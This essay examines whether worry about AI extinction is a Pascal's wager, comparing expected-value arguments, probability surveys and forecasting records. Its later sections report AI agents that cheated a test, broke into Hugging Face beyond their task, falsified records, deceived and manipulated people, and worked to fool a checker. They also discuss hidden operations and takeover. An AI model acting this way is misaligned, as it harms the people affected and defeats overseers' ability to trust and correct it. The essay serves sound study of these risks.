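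Müller and Cannon object that a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything, including ethics, so it would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the AI would have to judge any new goal by the one it already has. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its current one. He admits that the AI might stop if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on. He doubts this but gives it some probability, and concludes that it reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

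Häggström explains in a footnote that he doesn't mean "very small" when he calls the risk "nonzero", though people tend to hear it that way, and that he is not making an argument like Pascal's wager. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at roughly 10%. But this figure doesn't follow from the two premises, since someone could accept both and still put the risk at 1 in a million. He refers readers to a book for his reasons.

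### The present-lives argument

The most down-to-earth argument counts only people who are alive now:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. Some people can make that chance slightly smaller.
3. More than eight billion people are alive, so even a slight reduction saves a great many lives in expectation.
4. So the people who can reduce the risk should do so, unless the cost is very high.

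Gowers applies this to mathematicians. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more good than better mathematics, especially in the short term, but he thinks the problem needs everyone who can help. Gowers agrees that mathematicians should reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if they can, since that would save over eight million lives in expectation.

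The "if" is important because Gowers offers the 0.1 as an illustration, not as an estimate of what mathematicians can achieve. He has another reason for joining the panel. He says he isn't as worried as Tsimerman, but he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes this high he wants as many people as possible to think about the question. This argument would appeal even to somebody who had no idea whether the risk was 10% or 0.01%.

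Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* addresses the United States government and tries to estimate how much government action would reduce the risk. It considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Its baseline uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

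They then list things the government could pay for, such as prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, needs a price for each expected life saved. Agencies get this from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation goes as follows:

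- **Expected American lives saved:** a catastrophe kills at least five in every nine people, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives.
- **Value of those lives:** at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, about $1.27 trillion.
- **Value after discounting:** if the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, $646 billion.

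The package is therefore worth more than its cost, even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which is still more than the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more likely. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

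The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The paper defends it by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. The package also covers three dangers at once, and most of the money goes on pandemics, so it might be worth its cost even if the AI research achieved nothing. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This is a much easier target, though the government would still need some reason to think the research could meet it.

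### The astronomical-stakes argument

Shulman and Thornley wrote their paper partly to show that governments don't need a more famous argument, which counts everyone who could live in the future:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, an enormous number of people could live.
2. It would be a huge loss if those people never existed.
3. Somebody can reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by at least a minute amount.
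4. So that reduction is worth more than almost anything else they could do.

Nick Bostrom gave a well-known calculation in 2013. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if people live for about a hundred years each, there is room for

10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^16 lives

Now suppose someone reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 1 in 100, so this is 1 in 100 million, or 10^-8. The expected number of lives saved is

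10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

or 100 million. Bostrom regards this as a cautious estimate, because it leaves out space travel and digital minds, which he needed to get to 10^52. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive now, the same cut in risk saves 80. The extra lives all come from the future, so someone who thinks it is no loss if future people never exist will see no reason to prefer 100 million to 80.

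Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) gives the most careful version of the longtermist argument. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in what we ought to do now. The paper defends the strong form, on which these effects are the most important feature of our actions today. It applies this claim to a society deciding how to spend its money and to individuals choosing a charity or a career.

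They compare spending on the far future with malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000. That makes 0.025 lives for every $100, or 250,000 lives for $1 billion if the benefits scale up. They then look at estimates of how many people could live in the future:

| Scenario | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 10^14 |
| It spreads through the solar system | 10^27 |
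| It spreads through the Milky Way | 10^36 |
| It spreads through the Milky Way as digital minds | 10^45 |

If there will be 10^14 future people, spending $1 billion on reducing extinction risk does more good than spending it on bed nets as long as it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 400 million. If there will be 10^27, the cut only has to be more than 1 in 4 × 10^21.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that pessimism about the future makes little difference to the expected number of lives. A 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves that number, but a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. The largest scenario you take at all seriously therefore tends to account for nearly all of the total.

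They know that this invites the charge of fanaticism. They think most of their assumptions can be relaxed without harming the argument. For example, they say it still holds if people are averse to risk or give priority to the worse off. But they say the treatment of very small probabilities is a controversial assumption that may be essential. This matters because someone who accepts everything else in their paper might avoid the conclusion by ignoring tiny probabilities.

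Shulman and Thornley object to the astronomical-stakes argument on political grounds. A government that believed it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies underground to repopulate the world, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would vote that government out. Shulman and Thornley think an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much and would be politically feasible. So someone can want the government to spend much more on AI safety while refusing to use the astronomical-stakes argument. The objection doesn't show that the argument is wrong, since voters may care too little about future people.

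### The cannot-rule-it-out argument

Some advocates don't multiply anything. They say that a catastrophe this bad deserves serious attention even at a low probability, so long as nobody has excluded it. The philosopher Huw Price makes the case against journalists and scientists who wave the danger away. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from a simple safety rule for hazardous activities, which he thinks even well-qualified people easily overlook:

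1. The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.
2. The worst failure of AI could kill everyone.
3. Nobody has shown that this is improbable enough to ignore.
4. So we should take it seriously.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the rubber seals in its booster rockets to fail. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned of this danger six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers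 put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Because eight billion lives are at stake with AI, Price wants a much stricter standard and tries the accident rate of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out our species.

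Price therefore thinks that experts who dismiss the danger from AI need far better evidence than experts who warn of it. He compares this to an emergency room, which admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price criticises the editors of the journal *Nature*, who in a 2023 editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such warnings fearmongering. He doesn't think they could have had the expertise to be so confident.

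The *Challenger* disaster is a better argument for listening to engineers than for worrying about remote possibilities. The engineers had found that a particular part was likely to fail in the cold, not merely that they couldn't rule out a disaster. NASA could have avoided the danger by waiting for warmer weather. Slowing down or redesigning AI could require vastly greater sacrifices than a few weeks' delay, and Price's principle doesn't provide a way to weigh them.

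The figure of 1 in 10 million is also hard to apply. It is a risk per flight, and nobody knows whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a new model, a year or the whole history of the technology. And if the threshold should be lower for bigger disasters, the figure is far too high. If a serious air accident kills 200 people, killing eight billion is 40 million times worse, so a proportionally lower threshold would be 1 in 400 trillion. Price calls his figure an upper limit but doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be.

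He acknowledges that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could use the principle to prohibit almost anything by claiming that the disaster would be big enough, which is Pascal's mugging. He thinks this worry is reasonable, but replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

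The second reply concedes a good deal, because its low bar matters only to people who think the risk is small, and the objection is relevant to them. If the probability of disaster is 10%, the present-lives argument is enough to show that it deserves attention, without a bar of 1 in 10 million. People who think the risk is small are left with Price's advice to trust experts. That advice is useful against a stranger in an alley, but Price himself says there are major figures on both sides of the debate about AI.

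The physicist Adrian Kent, who has written about catastrophic risk himself, asks for more before he will take a frightening hypothesis seriously. In 2000 he criticised physicists who had assessed the risk that a particle collider would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that might set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. They had put the probability at no more than about 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, that limit still allowed for more than 100,000 expected deaths, and he met a lot of resistance from colleagues.

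He now worries that the same kind of reasoning can get out of hand. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, says that before being swayed by a large number of expected lives, we need at least:

- a lower bound on the probability that we can be confident in;
- an upper bound on the impact;
- a survey of other hypotheses that have a similar or higher expected impact.

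The first condition excludes stories whose only support is that nobody can disprove them. The second stops people from raising the stakes whenever they need to. The third matters because many unlikely disasters might pass the other two, and we can't abandon all other work for each of them.

Kent applies these conditions to his own hypothesis that physicists will soon discover something beyond quantum theory that makes computers and AI far more powerful. He would like humans to find it while they can still steer AI. He describes two ways this could happen in the medium term and gives each a credence of 1%. He admits that he has no definitive answer to several questions his conditions raise, including whether the hypothesis would rank high on a list of known dangers, so he asks for a larger research effort to find out. This modest request is a good model for anyone whose main argument is that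 a danger can't be ruled out.

The arguments don't all use the same kind of probability. Price compares the baseline risk with a threshold, so he can argue that people should pay attention to the risk, but not that anything they could do would help. The other arguments need an estimate of how much difference the work would make.

| Source | Probability the argument uses | What is at stake | Who is asked to act |
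|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | Difference made: 0.1 percentage points | Over eight billion people alive now | Mathematicians |
| Shulman and Thornley | Difference made: at least 0.1 percentage points, for all three dangers | 330 million Americans | The US government |
| Bostrom | Difference made: a millionth of a percentage point | 10^16 future lives | Anyone trying to do the most good |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Difference made: enough to beat bed nets | 10^14 future lives or many more | Societies, donors and people choosing a career |
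| Price | Baseline risk: above 1 in 10 million, or lower | Eight billion people and the biosphere | Scientific institutions and others with influence |

### What probabilities do people state?

Kent's demand for a lower bound is hard to meet for AI because the available figures are opinions and vary widely, though this doesn't settle whether they deserve any trust. The people who gave them were also answering different questions, which is easy to miss when someone quotes only the number.

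The best-known figures come from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, the organisation ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered it. At least half of them said 5% or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median. The question set no deadline, and a respondent could have been thinking of a world in which everybody survives but machines are permanently in charge.

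Audiences can give very different answers from researchers. When the organisers of a Harvard event put a slightly reworded version of the survey's question to people who had chosen to come and hear about AI risk, the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the survey's original question. Those models learned from human writing, so their answers may reflect what people have written about the risk more than the risk itself.

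Some individual researchers give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the risk of extinction at about 50%. He also mentions reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could be lower, since the 70% figure assumes that neither happens.

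Some well-known figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. Experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A person could give either estimate and still think extinction was almost impossible.

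| Who | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Häggström | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | About 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Early 2020s | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2070 | More than 10% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
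| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% (reported) |
| Forecasting experts | 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. Ord gets his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Spread evenly over the century, that risk would be about 1% per decade. Hubinger's figure for the next decade is at least ten times higher, and a risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century.

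Some sceptics dismiss the danger without estimating its probability. A 2023 *Washington Post* article that Price criticises called it "a purely hypothetical risk", which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. The difference matters for the present-lives argument. Eliminating a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would save about eight million expected lives, as many as in Gowers's example. Eliminating a 1 in a million chance would save about 8,000, and a 1 in a trillion chance less than a hundredth of a life. With Bostrom's 10^16 future people, eliminating even the 1 in a trillion risk would save 10,000 expected lives.

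## Does concern about AI rest on a claim that no evidence can test?

Debates about whether concern about AI is a Pascal's wager can drift away from that question. A sceptic makes the comparison, and an advocate answers that the risk isn't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a large survey put it at 5%. The sceptic replies that such percentages have no basis. The advocate then names famous scientists who share the worry, and the sceptic says those scientists are unwittingly helping AI companies to shape regulation in their own favour.

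A reader can reach Pascal's conclusion without looking at any evidence about God, and many sceptics think that warnings about AI work the same way. They object to governments passing laws because of a belief that somebody reached by reasoning alone. An advocate who argues for a higher probability doesn't answer this objection. A man who is 90% sure that his neighbour is a spy, but can't say why, has given the police no better reason to search the house than if he were only 10% sure.

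### Where could a probability come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the strongest version of this charge in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They made the argument again in 2026, adding the word "still" to the title. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, they argue, everyone would want to see the evidence, and people should demand the same of forecasts about AI. They say that a forecaster can try to convince a doubter with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction by AI.

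Past cases are most useful for forecasting when they closely resemble the event, as in car insurance. They can still help with something as unusual as Greece leaving the euro, which forecasters could compare to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have drawn comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

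A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine matching the human brain would need about as many computations as the brain does. That assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the machine.

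That leaves judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

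Records are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare events, though an excellent record might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

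G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and lowers his score only slightly each time. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, his average score is at most about 0.0001 lower than F's. Luck shifts an average over N forecasts by roughly √(0.1/N), which after 10,000 forecasts is about 0.003, or thirty times the gap. Showing reliably that F is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under this rule, and about a trillion under another popular rule, the Brier score.

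The logarithmic rule also gives forecasters a reason to overstate small risks. Someone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who overstates a remote danger loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to become forecasters, which would push estimates up further. They also mention reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for making laws, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are wrong.

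One of their readers also said it was unclear what the baseline risk from AI would mean. You can estimate the danger from an asteroid without counting human efforts to deflect it, but AI exists only because of human activity. Companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do as they are told, and nobody can describe a realistic world in which people build powerful AI and do nothing about its safety.

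This is a good reason for a government not to ban anything on the strength of a 10% estimate, but it doesn't show that concern about AI is a Pascal's wager. Suppose a company builds a dam to a new design. Nobody can calculate the chance that it will collapse this year, but if water starts seeping through the base, the owners have learned something about the risk and ought to act on it. Pascal's bettor has no such evidence to look for. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that people who worry about AI are in the bettor's position. They call their own argument empirical and accept that forecasts of extinction could in theory become reliable. They also want more forecasts of AI milestones and more studies of how AI changes people's work.

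### The calculation before the bomb

The Manhattan Project's physicists tested their fear that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and their colleagues calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions in the air could release it, so the fire couldn't keep itself going. The September 2026 essay that Homeland Security News Wire carried presents them as an example for the AI industry to follow.

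The essay contrasts this with a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The essay accepts that people should investigate such possibilities, but points out that most of the public can't check what the newest models can do and has to trust the companies that build them. Ball similarly complains that the press accepted that month's warnings from Anthropic researchers because of where they worked and hardly asked what the claims were based on.

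Bethe and Konopinski could do their calculation because they knew which reactions to look at. Nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a superintelligent AI, and a critic may say that this is the flaw in the warnings. But the physicists' answer also allowed the bomb test to go ahead, and in the essay's words they kept investigating "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". If AI companies followed this example, they would need evidence of safety before they built a dangerous system, so the lack of a calculation would be a reason not to go ahead. The comparison is limited, though, because the bomb test was a single event that people could have postponed, while AI develops through many small steps, most of them harmless.

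Some opponents of regulation say that a few scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, nothing happened, and AI is now going through the same stage of exotic fears. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* replies that only a minority of the physicists had that fear, whereas all the inventors and leaders of the field of AI admit that AI may bring physical disaster. This exaggerates the agreement about AI. Nick Clegg, for example, expressed scepticism about speculative predictions while he was a senior executive at Meta. A better reply is that the fear of ignition went away because physicists did the calculations. It doesn't follow that a fear is groundless when nobody has been able to do comparable calculations.

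### Four claims in one

"AI will kill everyone" is hard to test because it combines several claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI with a badly specified goal would have the same reasons to protect itself as the one that makes paperclips. It might improve itself until it was far more intelligent than its makers. When they noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, the AI would resist, and by then it would be able to stop them.

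Concern about AI rests on claims about what AI systems can do, how they will behave, whether people can correct them and whether they could cause human extinction. People can look for evidence about each claim before a catastrophe, though some are much easier to study than others.

| Claim | Possible evidence for it | Possible evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will become capable enough to be dangerous | They complete longer and harder tasks without help | Progress stalls for years despite heavy spending |
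| They will do things that nobody wanted | They break rules, and do it more as they become more capable | Rule-breaking gets rarer, even when nobody seems to be checking |
| People will fail to correct them | Developers find misconduct and can't stop it | Developers stop it and it doesn't come back |
| The result will be extinction | Specialists find a way it could happen | Specialists find that the proposed ways wouldn't kill everyone |

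The probability that all the parts are true is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier parts are true. Suppose someone gives them 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%. The product is 2.4%. If new evidence persuades them to raise the second figure to 90%, the product rises to 4.3%. If instead AI progress stalls and they cut the first figure to 8%, it falls to 0.24%. Evidence can therefore change how concerned this person is, even though nobody can test extinction directly.

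By the same arithmetic, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the final number. Suppose everybody agreed on 80%, 90% and 30% for the first three parts, but estimates of the fourth ranged from 0.1% to 90%. Estimates of the final number would then range from 0.02% to 19%. Evidence about the first three parts can move these estimates up or down without bringing them much closer together.

### How well did forecasters predict AI progress?

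Capability is the easiest part to check, and the 2022 tournament has already tested some people's expectations about it. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

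Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
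| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did.

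Superforecasters had given extinction by AI a much lower probability than the AI experts had, and they were also more surprised by AI's progress. This is some reason to give their low estimate less weight, but not a strong one, because the four results are closely related, so someone who misjudged one would probably have misjudged the rest. A gold medal in mathematics is also limited evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI.

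The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the people who forecast the near future best were more worried about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, so neither critics nor advocates can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested giving more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, but the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

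These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that we can't use a track record to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

### What have AI systems done that nobody wanted?

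The best evidence about AI conduct comes from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

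OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a program through one particular weakness. By mistake, the test included tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, which its designers estimated at 30% to 40% of the total. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within hours they worked out a way to cheat that would produce the answer to any task.

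They could then have submitted the answers and received full marks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had found the answers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which didn't exist. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked, although they recognised that it was outside their task. More than 7% of the transcripts contain records that the agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

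Nobody had asked for any of this, so it is strong evidence that capable systems can break rules on a large scale while pursuing an ordinary goal, but much weaker evidence that they want to harm people. The Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the others. This counts against the prediction that every AI system will try to preserve itself, though it is consistent with many systems working towards the same goal.

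The investigation had limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agreement with OpenAI also left out how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper investigation should explain this and find out whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

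Other organisations have had similar trouble. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes an incident report from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, about an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a security test. The agent invented human identities to win approval, and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when somebody challenged it. It also contacted real people and tried to manipulate them, which the institute had never seen an agent do before.

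The Decoder reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such conduct has therefore happened repeatedly, but nobody can tell how common it is without knowing how many tasks went normally.

### Could people still correct them?

The evidence on whether people can correct AI systems is mixed. OpenAI had already discovered an earlier breach of the same internal system in the first days of July. On 6 July it replaced the system, which wiped the messages that agents had left there, and it restarted its experiments the next day. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the new system. People had noticed late, and their first repair had failed. However, OpenAI says that after the attack it deactivated the model behind about 95% of the activity and restricted access to it.

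That leaves open what would happen with a system much more capable than its makers. Some advocates fear that such a system would behave well until nobody could stop it. They may be right, but this fear can turn concern about AI into a Pascal's wager. If people treat misconduct in a test as evidence of danger and good conduct as evidence that the AI is hiding something, no test result can reassure them.

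An advocate can avoid making an untestable claim by saying what traces a hidden plan would leave. METR faced a small version of this problem. If an agent had falsified its transcript perfectly, the investigators could not have detected it. But they reasoned that agents were unlikely to go straight from clumsy experiments to perfect concealment, so they expected to find some attempts in between. They found none. That is ordinary evidence, though not proof, and a few half-successful attempts would have changed their view.

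Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expresses more alarm than the report she worked on. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Moody quotes her as saying it feels more than 50% of the way from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That figure is hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. But she also thinks that within six months agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Researchers can test for that capability and could find that her prediction was wrong.

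Evidence about extinction itself will have to come mostly from outside AI research. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everybody, he says, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible is a scientific question that AI safety researchers haven't settled. The same applies to scenarios involving nuclear weapons. He thinks people who took these dangers seriously would demand more spending on epidemiology and disarmament, and he finds it odd that they talk mainly about AI.

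In another version, which Benthall attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI dominates humanity to ensure its own survival. Benthall would ask where such a system gets its energy and spare parts, how easily people could sabotage the supply, and who pays its running costs. These are good questions, and advocates who can't answer them should say so when they talk about extinction. But people can investigate them, so they count against the charge that concern about AI is a Pascal's wager, as well as against anyone who is confident of doom.

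### Might safety work make things worse?

One objection to Pascal's argument is that there might be a god who rewards unbelief. Similarly, people who work on AI safety have to consider that their efforts might raise the risk from AI or cause deaths in some other way.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for later. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair but not decisive, since a driver can know that rain makes a road more dangerous without knowing how dangerous it was when dry. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have to explain how restrictions would increase the risk.

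One candidate is an arms race. A *Nature* editorial claimed that talk of an AI doomsday makes the technology sound all-powerful and so encourages countries to compete. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this claim but find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply.

There is better evidence that efforts to reduce AI risk can backfire in a less dramatic way. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous hacking abilities so that they can prepare for them. The attack on Hugging Face and the incident at the AI Security Institute both happened during tests of this kind, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An effort to measure a danger therefore helped to cause real harm, but the harm was far short of extinction,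 and the obvious remedy is to contain the tests better.

Delaying AI could also cause deaths if AI would have led to new medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that slowing AI down by a year postpones treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. The two effects cancel out only at that figure, so someone who thinks the delay would cut the risk by a whole percentage point should accept it, while someone who thinks it would make no difference should not.

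A more serious problem is not knowing whether a policy helps or harms. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a treaty would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it would raise it by the same amount. The treaty then lowers the risk by 0.02 points on average, which saves 1.6 million expected lives. But if the chance that it lowers the risk is really 45%, the treaty causes 800,000 expected deaths. Someone who can't tell 60% from 45% doesn't know whether to support the treaty, and the huge stakes make a mistake more harmful.

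Defenders of safety work can reply that they can gather more evidence, for example by studying whether restrictions in one country push development into another, or whether a training method reduces misconduct across successive models. The answers will probably differ between kinds of safety work, and a treaty that backfires would be no reason to stop testing models. Critics are right that an advocate needs some evidence about whether a policy helps or harms before multiplying its effect by eight billion. But the mere possibility of harm doesn't cancel the expected benefit, just as the mere possibility of a perverse god didn't refute Pascal.

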